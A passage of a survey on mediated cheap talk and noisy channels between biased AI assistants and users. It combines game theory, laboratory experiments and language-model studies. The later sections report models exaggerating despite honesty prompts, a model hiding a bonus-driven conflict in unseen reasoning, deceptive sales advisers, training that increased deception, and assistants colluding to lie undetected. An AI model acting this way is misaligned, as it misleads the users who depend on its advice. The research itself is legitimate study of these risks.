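A platform can combine the reports for the user. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz study a platform that collects reports from two informed senders, neither of which can commit to a policy, and then recommends an action to the receiver. With two reports, the platform can help a user who can only buy or not buy, whereas a mediator with one sender is useless to that user.

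In the earlier example, the product suits one user in three. Suppose two assistants both know whether it fits and both always want a sale. The platform recommends buying if both report a good fit and recommends against it if they disagree. If both report a bad fit, it recommends buying one time in ten. When the product doesn't fit and one assistant says so, the other has a 10 per cent chance of a sale if it is also honest and none if it lies. Both report honestly, and the user's expected gain is 0.27, compared with zero if neither said anything (own calculation).

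The small chance of a bad recommendation gives each assistant a reason to be honest. Without it, two reports of a bad fit would never lead to a sale, so an assistant would lose nothing by lying and would gain if the other lied too. Even with the 10 per cent rule, an assistant stays honest only if it believes the other oversells an unsuitable product less than one time in eleven.

If one assistant always wants a sale and the other never does, the platform can't learn anything from them. When they disagree, it doesn't know which one lied, and any response that punishes one rewards the other.

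### Competition between misaligned assistants

Opposed interests are much more useful when assistants can commit to a policy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models several AI providers that each choose a rule for how their assistant will converse. The user knows these rules when deciding how to use the assistants. Each provider cares about what the user ends up doing and may want a different outcome than the user does.

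The central condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In geometric terms, the user's payoff function lies within ε of the convex hull of the providers' payoff functions, apart from a constant. No single provider has to be close to the user. In an example from the paper, a doctor consults assistants that care about patients but also favour the drugs of the companies that sponsor them. Each drug has one manufacturer, so if every manufacturer has an assistant, the biases cancel out in the average.

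Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned assistant would provide, minus 2ε. This holds if the user tries out the assistants and then picks the best one. It also holds if the user consults all of them, as long as a perfectly aligned assistant could have taught the user the best action.

If one provider switched to the rule a perfectly aligned assistant would use, the user would do at least as well as with that assistant, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. In equilibrium, no provider gains from switching, so the weighted average of their gains can't be positive. That average is within 2ε of the user's gain, so the user is at most 2ε worse off in equilibrium than with the aligned assistant.

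To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, score 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt and treated the scores as the user's values. A hundred rewordings of the prompt served as the imperfect assistants. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single assistant. In a similar test with average human film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71 per cent when the weights had to add up to 1. In that test, the simple average of all the assistants did worse than the best single assistant. On opinion-poll questions, combinations of nine language models matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

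These results are weaker evidence for the guarantee than the percentages suggest. Cutting squared error by 52 per cent lowers the typical error by only 31 per cent (own calculation), and ε, as defined above, is the largest error over all actions and states, not the typical one. When the user picks one assistant, the proof also works with a looser condition that counts only outcomes that could arise in equilibrium. The moral test also used the same model for the user and the assistants, so it couldn't detect a bias in the model itself.

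Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of small games with up to six providers, in which the user picks one assistant. The user never did worse than the theory predicts, and in most of the games did significantly better with two providers than with one.

### Without commitment, the guarantee disappears

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) shows that no such result can hold for every equilibrium in pure cheap talk. The second assistant can always send uninformative messages while the user listens only to the first, so any equilibrium outcome with one assistant is also possible with two.

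Better equilibria do exist, but they depend on the second adviser. In the equilibrium described here, adding an assistant with the opposite bias helps only if it is less biased than the first. Suppose the value of a product to the user is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. One assistant recommends buying whenever the value is above −0.4, and following its advice gives the user an average of 0.21. A second assistant recommends buying only if the value is above 0.2. If the user buys only when both agree, the average rises to 0.24, close to the 0.25 that full information would give. But if the second assistant's threshold is 0.6, the user does best to buy even when the two disagree, and the average is again 0.21 (own calculation).

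Sanesi and Vaccari are more optimistic about cases where false reports carry a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. An assistant that nobody listens to then tells the truth to avoid the penalty, which makes it worth listening to. They find that adding an opposing source makes the user better off if that source's penalty for lying is high enough, at least under the rule they use to choose among equilibria. For AI assistants, such a penalty might come from audits or from training against false statements. The same measures would also discourage a single assistant from lying.

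### If the assistants share a bias

A bias that all providers share appears in every weighted average of their goals, so adding more providers doesn't remove it. In the drug example, the sponsors' biases cancel out only if the patient needs one of the drugs. If no treatment is also an option, each of n assistants still favours its own sponsor's drug over nothing, and the average contains 1/n of that bias towards prescribing. This is small with many sponsors, but it wouldn't shrink at all if every sponsor gained from any prescription (own calculation).

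In schemes where assistants check each other, the assistants could lie together. Two assistants that both want the user to buy slightly more will each report their digit honestly if each expects the other to. But if both report the digits for a state four cells higher, they get what they want, and the user sees nothing unusual. They could do this without exchanging messages, because two copies of the same model, given the same facts, might make the same choice.

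How much a shared bias matters under commitment also depends on which sales the providers earn from. Suppose two providers both want to sell every user a product that suits one in three, and each benefits from a sale whichever assistant the user consulted. Both can recommend the product to every user it suits and to half of those it doesn't. Users then gain nothing from the advice, and neither provider wants to improve it, because that would reduce sales. If each provider instead earns only from users who choose its assistant, a provider with slightly better advice than its rival attracts every user, and the only equilibrium is for both to be honest (own calculation).

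## Laboratory experiments with people

A mediator helps only if people find the equilibrium that makes it useful. Even a well-designed rule can fail if receivers don't understand what garbling does to a message. Economists have tested this by paying students to play small versions of these games, usually with a computer as the mediator.

### Direct talk against mediated talk

Blume and colleagues ran what they believe was the first experiment to compare direct and mediated cheap talk. The figures below come from a 2019 draft of their paper, *Mediated Talk: An Experiment*. The game has two equally likely states, s and t, and the receiver chooses among three actions. Each pair of payoffs lists the sender's first.

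| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| State t | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

A receiver who doesn't know the state picks R, which pays 95 on average, compared with 60 for L or C. Both sides would gain if the sender could reveal state s, but a sender in state t would then claim to be in state s too, as in the pigeon example. In every equilibrium of direct talk, the receiver ignores the message and picks R.

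The mediator works like the unreliable pigeon. It always passes on "t" unchanged, but it turns "s" into "t" half the time. A receiver who reads "s" picks L, and one who reads "t" picks R, because R is then worth 93.3 and C is worth 80. In state t, the sender gets 130 by telling the truth and an average of 105 by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

The subjects were 456 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Each kept the same role for 60 rounds, with randomly chosen partners, and learned the true state after every round. Two treatments used direct talk and three used a mediator. The treatments also differed in whether messages named states or actions.

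| | Predicted | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender in state t claims s, direct talk | 100% | 61% | 88% |
| Sender in state t claims s, mediator | 0% | 21% | 25% |
| Receiver picks L in state s, direct talk | 0% | 42% | 13% |
| Receiver picks L in state s, mediator | 50% | 37% | 35% |
| Sender's payoff, direct talk | 95 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| Sender's payoff, mediator | 107.5 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
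| Receiver's payoff, direct talk | 95 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| Receiver's payoff, mediator | 100 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

(The predicted payoffs are own calculations.)

Many senders were honest at first even without a mediator, and receivers often believed them. This trust wore off as senders learned to exploit it and receivers learned to expect lies. With the mediator, senders were more honest from the start and mostly stayed that way.

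In the last ten rounds, the mediator raised each side's payoff by about 5 points. That is nearly all of the receiver's predicted gain but only two fifths of the sender's. Even with the mediator, receivers earned less than the 95 points they could have expected from ignoring every message and picking R.

Much of the shortfall came from receivers who picked C after reading "t", which they did 23 per cent of the time with the mediator. This was a mistake whatever they believed about the sender, because at least half of the senders in state s produce a "t". The probability of state t after a "t" is therefore never above two thirds, and R is always better than C. Blume and colleagues suggest that about 20 per cent of subjects played as if there were no mediator.

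When a receiver picks C instead of R after an honest "t", the receiver loses about 13 points on average and the sender loses about 97. If receivers had picked R instead each time, senders would have earned about 14 points more, which is two thirds of the gap between their actual and predicted payoffs. The mistake also weakens the incentive to be honest. Given how receivers actually responded, a sender in state t gained only 3 or 4 points by telling the truth, not the predicted 25 (own calculations), so it is not so surprising that a quarter of these senders still lied.

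Blume and colleagues deliberately chose a noisier rule for the mediator than the best one, to give receivers a clear reason to pick R. If the mediator changed "s" to "t" only 30 per cent of the time, the predicted payoffs would rise to 112.5 and 102, but a receiver who read "t" would be indifferent between R and C (own calculation).

### When the words don't fit the rule

In the 2019 draft, it made no difference whether messages named states or actions. The version that Blume and colleagues published in 2023 adds that the mediator improved communication with several languages that conformed with its rule but failed with one that didn't.

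They explain this with a *level-k* model, in which people start from the literal meaning of a message and reason a few steps from there. The simplest sender tells the literal truth, the simplest receiver believes it, and more sophisticated players respond to simpler ones.

The literal meanings of the messages can conflict with the mediator's rule. Suppose the mediator garbled "t" instead of "s". If senders spoke literally, every "t" that got through would prove that the state was t, and the receiver would pick C. Senders in state t would then say "s" to avoid C, and communication would break down. A good equilibrium would still exist, in which senders say "t" in state s and "s" in state t, but people who start from literal meanings wouldn't find it (own calculation).

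The two cases are identical in standard theory, which doesn't account for what words mean. According to Blume and colleagues, the level-k model correctly predicted the result for the nonconforming language, while a series of standard criteria for choosing among equilibria did not. A mediator between an assistant and a user would therefore probably work better if the assistant could benefit from the mediator by reporting in plain language.

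### Randomized response

Survey researchers have used garbling since 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed *randomized response* for asking about sensitive subjects such as drug use or theft. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 900 employees have stolen from it. Each employee privately rolls a die and gives the company only a yes or a no. Those who roll 1 to 4 answer the question "Have you stolen from the company?" and those who roll 5 or 6 answer "Do you have a clean record?"

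Let p be the probability of getting the sensitive question, π the true share of thieves and λ the share of yes answers. If everyone is honest,

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π),

and the company can solve for the share of thieves:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Here p is 2/3, so π = 3λ − 1. If 360 of the 900 employees say yes, λ is 0.4 and the estimated share of thieves is 20 per cent. A yes raises the probability that a particular employee is a thief only from 20 to 33 per cent, and a no lowers it to 11 per cent. This privacy reduces precision, so the company would need 13.5 times as many respondents to match the precision of honest answers to a direct question (own calculation).

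In randomized response, the respondent garbles the answer, whereas a mediator garbles a report after the sender has submitted it. An employee who cares only about looking innocent can therefore ignore the die and say no. The method needs people who place some value on honesty, as in a model that Lars Ljungqvist published in 1993. Suppose an employee values honesty at a quarter of the harm from certain exposure, and that the harm rises in proportion to suspicion. If asked directly, a thief who answers honestly suffers the full harm. With the die, saying yes instead of no adds only 33 − 11 = 22 per cent of that harm, so the thief answers honestly. But if everyone always said no, the company might take any yes as a confession. The harm from saying yes would then outweigh the value of honesty even for innocent employees, so everyone saying no is also an equilibrium (own calculations).

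Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Eliciting private information with noise*, tested the method using payments for truthful answers in place of a preference for honesty. The payment was too small to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning but large enough under randomized response. Randomized response increased truth-telling, including when the truth made the respondent look worse, but subjects still did not always tell the truth. Their behaviour fitted equilibria in which answers are informative but not always true.

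Partial honesty can seriously distort the estimate. If a quarter of the thieves who get the sensitive question say no, the estimated share of thieves falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The same rate of lying would lower a direct survey's estimate only to 15 per cent. False answers from innocent employees can distort the estimate even more. If every thief is honest but a quarter of the innocent employees who should say yes say no, the estimate is zero (own calculations). Blume and colleagues warn in a supplement that analysts who trust the method to produce honest answers may misread the results.

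In the 2013 working paper, Blume and colleagues also measured how much an answer revealed about the respondent. Randomized response significantly reduced that information, even though more answers were true. The theft example shows how this can happen. If half the thieves lie when asked directly, an answer conveys 0.27 bits of information on average. With the die and complete honesty, it conveys only 0.05 bits (own calculation). The method is better suited to Warner's goal of an unbiased estimate for a whole population than to a user who has to act on the information in a single answer.

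John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, report nine experiments in which respondents feared that an innocent yes would look like an admission. In several of them, randomized response produced lower estimates than direct questioning, and some estimates were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or the researchers merely described it that way. A simple change that eased the fear of misinterpretation also reduced the problem.

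This may help explain why *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the method after half a century. Software can avoid the problem. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) notes that companies such as Google and Apple collect usage data with methods of this kind, which can add the noise on the user's own device. The program follows the rule whether or not a yes looks bad, so it acts more like a mediator than like a respondent with a die.

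### More honesty but no more peace

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, studied two players who try to divide 100 points. Each player privately knows whether they are strong or weak. If they fail to agree, they fight, and only 70 points are left. Two equally matched players get 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one gets all 70.

With direct talk, the players told each other whether they were strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then made demands. With a computer mediator, they sent these messages privately, and the computer either proposed a division or refused to mediate, which led to a fight. Its program was the optimal one from a 2015 paper by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani. When strong and weak players were equally common, the program worked as follows:

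- For two players who said they were weak, it proposed an equal split.
- If only one said they were strong, it proposed 70 for that player and 30 for the other five times in eight, and an equal split otherwise.
- If both said they were strong, it proposed an equal split half the time and refused to mediate otherwise.

The threat of refusal discourages weak players from claiming to be strong. A strong player offered an equal split can't tell whether the opponent is weak, so may accept it.

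The 12 sessions had 12 subjects each, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Every subject played 20 rounds with direct talk, 20 with the computer, and a version in which other subjects acted as mediators. The chance of being strong was one in two in half the sessions and one in three in the other half.

| | Weak players who admit it | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being strong 1/2** | | |
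| Direct talk | 31% | 57% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% |
| Computer mediator, theory | 100% | 87.5% |
| **Chance of being strong 1/3** | | |
| Direct talk | 30% | 49% |
| Human mediator | 49% | 40% |
| Computer mediator | 64% | 46% |
| Computer mediator, theory | 100% | 77.8% |

The computer roughly doubled the share of weak players who admitted their weakness, but it didn't make peace more common than direct talk did.

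When half the players are strong, the theoretical result depends on fighting and accepting an equal split being worth exactly the same to a strong player. A strong player who is offered an equal split has a 4/7 chance of facing another strong player, so fighting would bring an average of 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 points, the same as the computer offers. If just one weak player in ten claims to be strong, fighting becomes worth 50.3 points, and the strong player should refuse the split (own calculation). Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has this effect in equilibrium. If strong players always rejected equal splits, peace would fall from 87.5 to 56 per cent even if everyone told the truth (own calculation).

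In the experiment, strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of equal splits. This rate is lower than the equilibrium with some lying predicts, but high enough to eliminate the mediator's advantage.

When a third of the players are strong, the computer never offers an equal split to someone who claims to be strong, so this balance does not matter. But a strong player can claim to be weak, reject whatever the computer offers and earn as much as by being honest. Weak opponents then get nothing from the fight, when they could have had 30 points. Strong players lied often, perhaps because they wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight.

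Most subjects lost very little by departing from the best strategy in these ways. Given how others played, more than 90 per cent of subjects lost less than 5 per cent of the best available payoff when they were strong, and 64 per cent lost less than that when they were weak. Experience therefore gave them little reason to change, even though every fight destroyed 30 points.

Casella and colleagues suggest trying a program that gives players a definite reason to comply. For example, when half the players are strong, the computer could propose an equal split to two strong players 30 per cent of the time and to unequal pairs 20 per cent of the time. Players would then do strictly better both by being honest and by accepting an equal split, and the theoretical rate of peace would still be 82.5 per cent. A strong player should accept as long as no more than a quarter of weak players claim to be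 strong (own calculations). In the experiment, more than a quarter of weak players hid their weakness, so even this margin might be too small.

Blume and colleagues' mediator had such a margin and did improve payoffs. The two games differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the margin made the difference. Still, a designer of a real mediator would be wise to give up some of the theoretical gain for a rule that tolerates mistakes.

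### Whistleblowing and secret revisions

In their 2024 survey, Blume and colleagues describe two more experiments. Chassang and Zehnder (2019) studied whistleblowing in organizations and compared direct questions, randomized response and a mediator. The mediator improved the flow of information, as theory predicts. Randomized response did better than the theoretical prediction of no effect.

A mediator can protect employees in a way that a direct question can't, by sometimes filing a complaint when an employee has reported nothing. Suppose one employee in ten has seen misconduct and reports it, and the mediator files a complaint after every report and for one in five of the other employees. Only 36 per cent of complaints then come from a report, so a manager who sees one can't be sure that the employee spoke up (own calculation).

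Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested the effect of commitment. The sender first chose a rule for how messages would depend on the state, and then, with some probability, could secretly replace the resulting message. The experiment varied that probability to cover the whole range from cheap talk to Bayesian persuasion.

In the earlier example of a product that suits one user in three, a fully committed seller also recommends it to half of the users it doesn't suit. If there is a one in four chance that the recommendation is secretly revised, users expect every revised recommendation to be "buy". To keep their trust, the seller has to choose a stricter rule that recommends the product to only a third of the users it doesn't suit. If revisions happen more than half the time, no rule is strict enough (own calculation).

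When senders could make false statements, more commitment led to more information, as theory predicts. But some senders were "commitment blind" and behaved as if they couldn't commit. In early results that Fréchette (2017) presented, messages in these treatments carried less information than the theory predicts. When senders could only make verifiable statements, messages carried more than predicted, and commitment reduced the amount. If developers behave like these senders, some may fail to use the credibility that an audit would give them.

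### Subjects who knew the rule

In both mediation experiments, students played games with only a few possible messages and actions. The researchers explained the mediator's rule in advance. Blume and colleagues gave subjects a quiz and a practice round, and Casella and colleagues displayed the computer's program on a screen throughout. Subjects also played the same game at least 20 times. Someone who asks an assistant for advice on a purchase usually has none of these advantages, and may never find out whether the advice was good.

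The equilibrium can hold even if some people ignore the mediator. In the game of Blume and colleagues, a sender in state t should stay honest as long as no more than 5 in 17 receivers (29 per cent) respond as if there were no mediator. If senders and receivers are equally likely to ignore the mediator, the limit for the whole equilibrium is 2 in 9 (22 per cent). The subjects were close to that limit, at about 20 per cent, even though the rule had been explained to them. The share would presumably be much higher among users who have never heard of the mediator.

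The same problem would affect the shopping assistant. With the best noisy channel at a bias of 1/4, an informed shopper buys 1/4 after the message "low". A shopper who takes the message literally buys only 1/12 and loses a third of the mediator's benefit, even if the assistant stays honest (own calculation). If many shoppers did this, the assistant would become less willing to say "low".

The version with human mediators comes closest to an unknown rule in these experiments. Casella and colleagues didn't tell the players how those mediators would decide, and the players were less honest and reached peace less often than with the computer. But the human mediators also followed different rules and couldn't commit to them, so it isn't clear how much the players' ignorance mattered. A cleaner test would use the same computer program throughout and explain it to only some of the players.

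## Experiments with language models as biased advisers

In the theory, mediators and noisy channels help when an assistant is vague because its user has learned to discount what it says. The right amount of noise makes the assistant willing to say more. Noise would only destroy information from an assistant that told its user everything despite its bias, and language models with no training in the game mostly behave like such an assistant.

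### The truth plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model received the state to six decimal places, its bias b and the payoff rule, then wrote one short message. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. One prompt only described the game, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Every model received the same 200 states for each combination of bias and prompt.

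The original plan covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The team later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3) and two more prompts, which brought the total to 39,569 calls. Llama broke the format rules in 16 per cent of its messages, so the pooled results exclude it.

The receiver was a statistical program, the *decoder*, which learned from the logged messages how to estimate the state and used that estimate as its action. The main measure, *normalized mutual information*, is the share of the uncertainty about the state that a message removes. It is calculated with the scale divided into 20 equal bins, and ranges from 0 for babbling to 1 for full honesty.

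| Bias b | Information, best equilibrium | Information, models | Sender's loss, best equilibrium | Sender's median loss, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows.

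The models typically reported the state plus their bias, and with no bias they reported the state exactly. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers they gave were within 0.002 of ω + b. A third of those numbers came from the prompt that asked for honesty, so the models exaggerated even when asked to be honest. The biased models' messages were therefore untruthful but highly informative. At b = 0.12, the sender's median loss implies a loss of only about 0.002 for the receiver, compared with 0.0352 in equilibrium (own calculation).

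Reporting ω + b is the best strategy against a user who believes the number. In the level-k model of the mediation experiments, a sender who does this is one step more sophisticated than a literal truth-teller. The three basic prompts may have encouraged this strategy because they omitted the theory's assumption that the receiver knows the sender's bias. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how these models would treat a user they knew to be wary.

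### Models that can find the equilibrium but don't use it

Another prompt specified that equilibrium messages name intervals and gave the number of intervals in the best equilibrium. The models had to find the boundaries themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 ranged from 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning did so in at most 0.5 per cent of their messages.

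The formula for the boundaries is probably in the models' training data, so they may have recalled it instead of working it out. As a check, the team also asked the models for two more intervals than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, against its instructions. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the instructions, using labels such as "Interval 9".

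Reasoning models also did better in the persuasion games of *Information Bargaining* (2025). Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched the known solutions closely enough to pass.

Telling the models about the equilibrium raised their own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The decoder adapts to whatever rule the sender follows, so it can undo a constant exaggeration but can't recover what a vague message leaves out. The test therefore resembles Bayesian persuasion, where a sender with these payoffs does best by revealing everything. Without commitment, a sender whose user subtracts b would add 2b instead of b. The models didn't do this, but their prompts didn't say that the user would subtract anything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness lowered their loss.

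### A decoder that misread the messages

The first analysis of the prompts with the hint gave the wrong answer. The planned decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked when every message was a plain number, but it treated "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale.

At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval partition in 80 per cent of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. After the team gave each message format its own rule, the same messages yielded six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The team obtained the percentages above by searching the text for correct intervals, without fitting anything.

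The planned method for counting intervals was also flawed, because it penalized each additional interval so heavily that it could never find more than two.

A relay that converts an assistant's messages into numbers could make the same kind of mistake. Such errors would add noise, but not the controlled noise that a mediator needs.

### What noise does to a transparent sender

Suppose the shopping assistant has a bias of b = 1/4 and always reports ω + 1/4. This example goes beyond the evidence, since the largest bias tested was 0.12. The noisy channel replaces one message in ten with a random one, which is the best error rate for a strategic sender at this bias.

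Without noise, a user who knows the bias subtracts 1/4 and learns the state exactly. With noise, the user gets the true state nine times in ten and an unrelated number otherwise, and can't tell which. The best response is to subtract 1/4 and then move a tenth of the way towards 1/2. The variance of the user's actions is then 0.81/12, so the loss is (1 − 0.81)/12 = 0.0158.

| How the assistant reports | What the user does | Loss without noise | Loss with 10% noise |
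|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically | Responds as in equilibrium | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| State plus bias | Subtracts the bias and allows for errors | 0 | 0.0158 |
| State plus bias | Takes the number literally | 0.0625 | 0.0792 |

(Own calculations. The strategic figures agree with the formulas in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026).)

The same noisy channel improves the outcome by 0.0208 with a strategic assistant and worsens it by 0.0158 with a transparent one. If a platform had to install the channel without knowing which kind of assistant would use it, the noise would help on average only when the chance of a strategic assistant was above 43 per cent, even if users could later tell the difference (own calculation).

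A user who takes the number literally loses b² = 0.0625, or 0.0521 if no purchase can exceed 1, which is still less than the loss from ignoring the assistant. Correcting the exaggeration removes the entire loss, while adding noise increases it.

The user can correct for the assistant's bias, b, by estimating it from the reports alone. If states average 1/2, the reports average 1/2 + b. After 100 reports, the remaining uncertainty about b adds less than 0.001 to the loss (own calculation). This works only while b stays the same. An assistant that noticed the correction and exaggerated more in response would be acting like the strategic sender in the theory.

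Noise would have made little difference at the biases in the experiment even if the models had been strategic. The best mediator cuts the equilibrium loss at those biases by at most 7 per cent, according to the formula in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (own calculation).

### Advice that contains no number

A user can easily subtract a bias when the advice is a number with a constant offset, but a recommendation to buy one product or cancel one project contains no number to correct.

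In an example from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model advises a company whose chief executive gets a bonus if operating income reaches $9.8 million. Projected income is $30,000 short, and ending a research programme would save $75,000. The model works through this arithmetic in reasoning the user doesn't see, then argues for moving the money to proven products on the grounds that past research spending is a sunk cost. In other cases, models mention the bonus openly but present it as a business reason for the advice instead of a conflict of interest. The user then knows about the bias but still can't tell what unbiased advice would have been.

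Models sometimes conceal information outright, too. *The Point of No Return* (2026) studies models in settings that reward deception, including roles as an investment adviser on commission and a car seller who knows of defects. Deceptive advisers recommended an inferior product with a higher commission, and deceptive sellers hid or played down a fault. The researchers collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, 2,500 of each from every model, so these counts don't show how common deception is.

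Direct correction can still work on recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favoured sponsored products and found that a short instruction from the user removed the effect in all of them, though this remedy didn't apply to harmful sponsored products. Like the exaggerated numbers, the favouritism seems to have been a habit that the models did not resist changing.

### Senders that learn in the game

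In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple learning programs play the sender and the receiver. Each program keeps a table of how well each choice has worked, usually picks the best one so far, and experiments less over time. The game has six equally likely states from 0 to 1. The researchers ran it 1,000 times at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

The programs nearly always ended up in or very close to an equilibrium, and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. Between b = 0.1 and b = 0.3, they settled on the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. At b = 1/4, the most a sender can credibly reveal in this six-state game is whether the state is 0 (own calculation). Above b = 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling.

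People and language models both tend to reveal more than equilibrium allows, but these learning programs don't. Full honesty is an equilibrium when the bias b is below 0.1, but the programs reach it only when b is almost zero. In the rest of that range, they reveal less than they could.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, used a similar learning sender but gave it a receiver who always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally. They proved that, once the bias is large enough to matter, the sender never settles on an equilibrium. In simulations with b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, its language kept changing in a steady cycle:

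1. In high states, the sender always uses the same few messages, each of which covers several states.
2. In lower states, it learns to use the message of a slightly higher state.
3. The receiver immediately marks that message down, so the sender moves to a higher one.
4. The abandoned message gradually loses its meaning. The receiver then responds to it with an action near the middle of the scale, and senders in middle states start using it again.

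Because the receiver always knows the current code, these cycles convey a lot of information. Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues expect communication to become less informative if the receiver lags behind the sender, as someone who uses an assistant only occasionally presumably would.

The study also shows how noise can harm a sender with no bias. A learning sender sometimes sends random messages to test their effects, so no message is fully reliable and the receiver keeps its responses closer to the middle. The sender then learns to exaggerate to offset this. With 21 states and no bias, the programs always achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible gain, but never all of it.

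A noisy channel would have the same effect. If the channel replaced one message in ten with a random one, an unbiased assistant that wanted the user to act on 0.2 would have to report 0.167 (own calculation). A platform that added noise to protect users from biased assistants would therefore give unbiased ones a reason to misreport.

### Whether training could produce a strategic sender

The two simulations used small tables of numbers, not language models, but they suggest that training would produce the sender the theory assumes only if the receiver's responses change as the sender changes. A model trained against a receiver with a fixed rule, such as believing every number or always subtracting 1/4, should learn only how much to exaggerate, because being vague would not help it.

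*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the simpler arrangement, training the sender by reinforcement learning while the receiver, another language model, stays fixed. A company that trained its assistant on the reactions of real users would be somewhere in between, because users learn to distrust advice, though perhaps slowly.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) shows that training language models to maximise their own payoff can make them less honest. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to bargain when one side knew more than the other. Deception increased even though it wasn't part of the reward and the training penalised large departures from the original model. When both sides trained together, they reached a one-sided outcome that destroyed much of the value of trading.

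Training can also make models less deceptive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning over whole conversations. A developer that can reliably reduce deception this way has less need for a mediator.

A trained salesbot may be more deceptive without being vague in a way that noise can reduce. It might tell specific lies that a buyer learns to recognise, or it might describe every car the same way. Noise can't help in the first case because the buyer already learns the truth, and it can't help in the second if the salesbot keeps giving the same description despite the noise.

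### Models that receive noisy messages

Mediation also depends on the receiver responding correctly to noise. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw an accurate thermometer but knew that it might be unreliable. From the second round on, they also saw one another's earlier estimates. Some groups saw these estimates unchanged. In other groups, the computer altered each estimate, either separately for each person who saw it or once for everyone who saw it.

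Groups with shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong temperature than groups with separate errors. Shared errors did more damage because they pushed several people in the same direction, not because people followed their peers more closely. Separate errors sometimes helped a group abandon a mistaken consensus.

GPT agents in a matched experiment reported lower confidence when messages were noisy, but they didn't show the same weakness for shared errors. This is mildly encouraging for a mediator whose receiver is a language model. But the noise changed each number by at most 5 on a scale from 50 to 250, and nobody had a reason to mislead. A mediator also needs the receiver to change its action by the right amount, which lower confidence alone doesn't ensure.

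The experiment also raises a problem for a mediator that serves many users. Suppose two shoppers ask the same assistant, with a bias of 1/4, about the same product. If each has a separate noisy channel and they compare messages, both channels fail together only one time in a hundred. The assistant then has more reason to exaggerate if it accounts for this, and the gain from noise falls from 0.0208 to 0.0129. With three shoppers it falls to 0.0051 (own calculations). The mediator could avoid this by sending everyone the same altered message, but shared errors of this kind did more harm in the human groups.

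A receiver might also recognise the noise. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models exchange lists of ten numbers before playing simple games. The models' choices depended on numbers the other model had written but not on random numbers from a computer, even though the prompt presented both in the same way. A noisy channel works only if the receiver can't distinguish the errors from real messages, so a mediator should probably substitute messages that the assistant might have written.

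### Promises between models

In most experiments on communication between language models, the messages are about what each model plans to do. These messages are also cheap talk, but the listener needs to predict an action rather than learn a fact.
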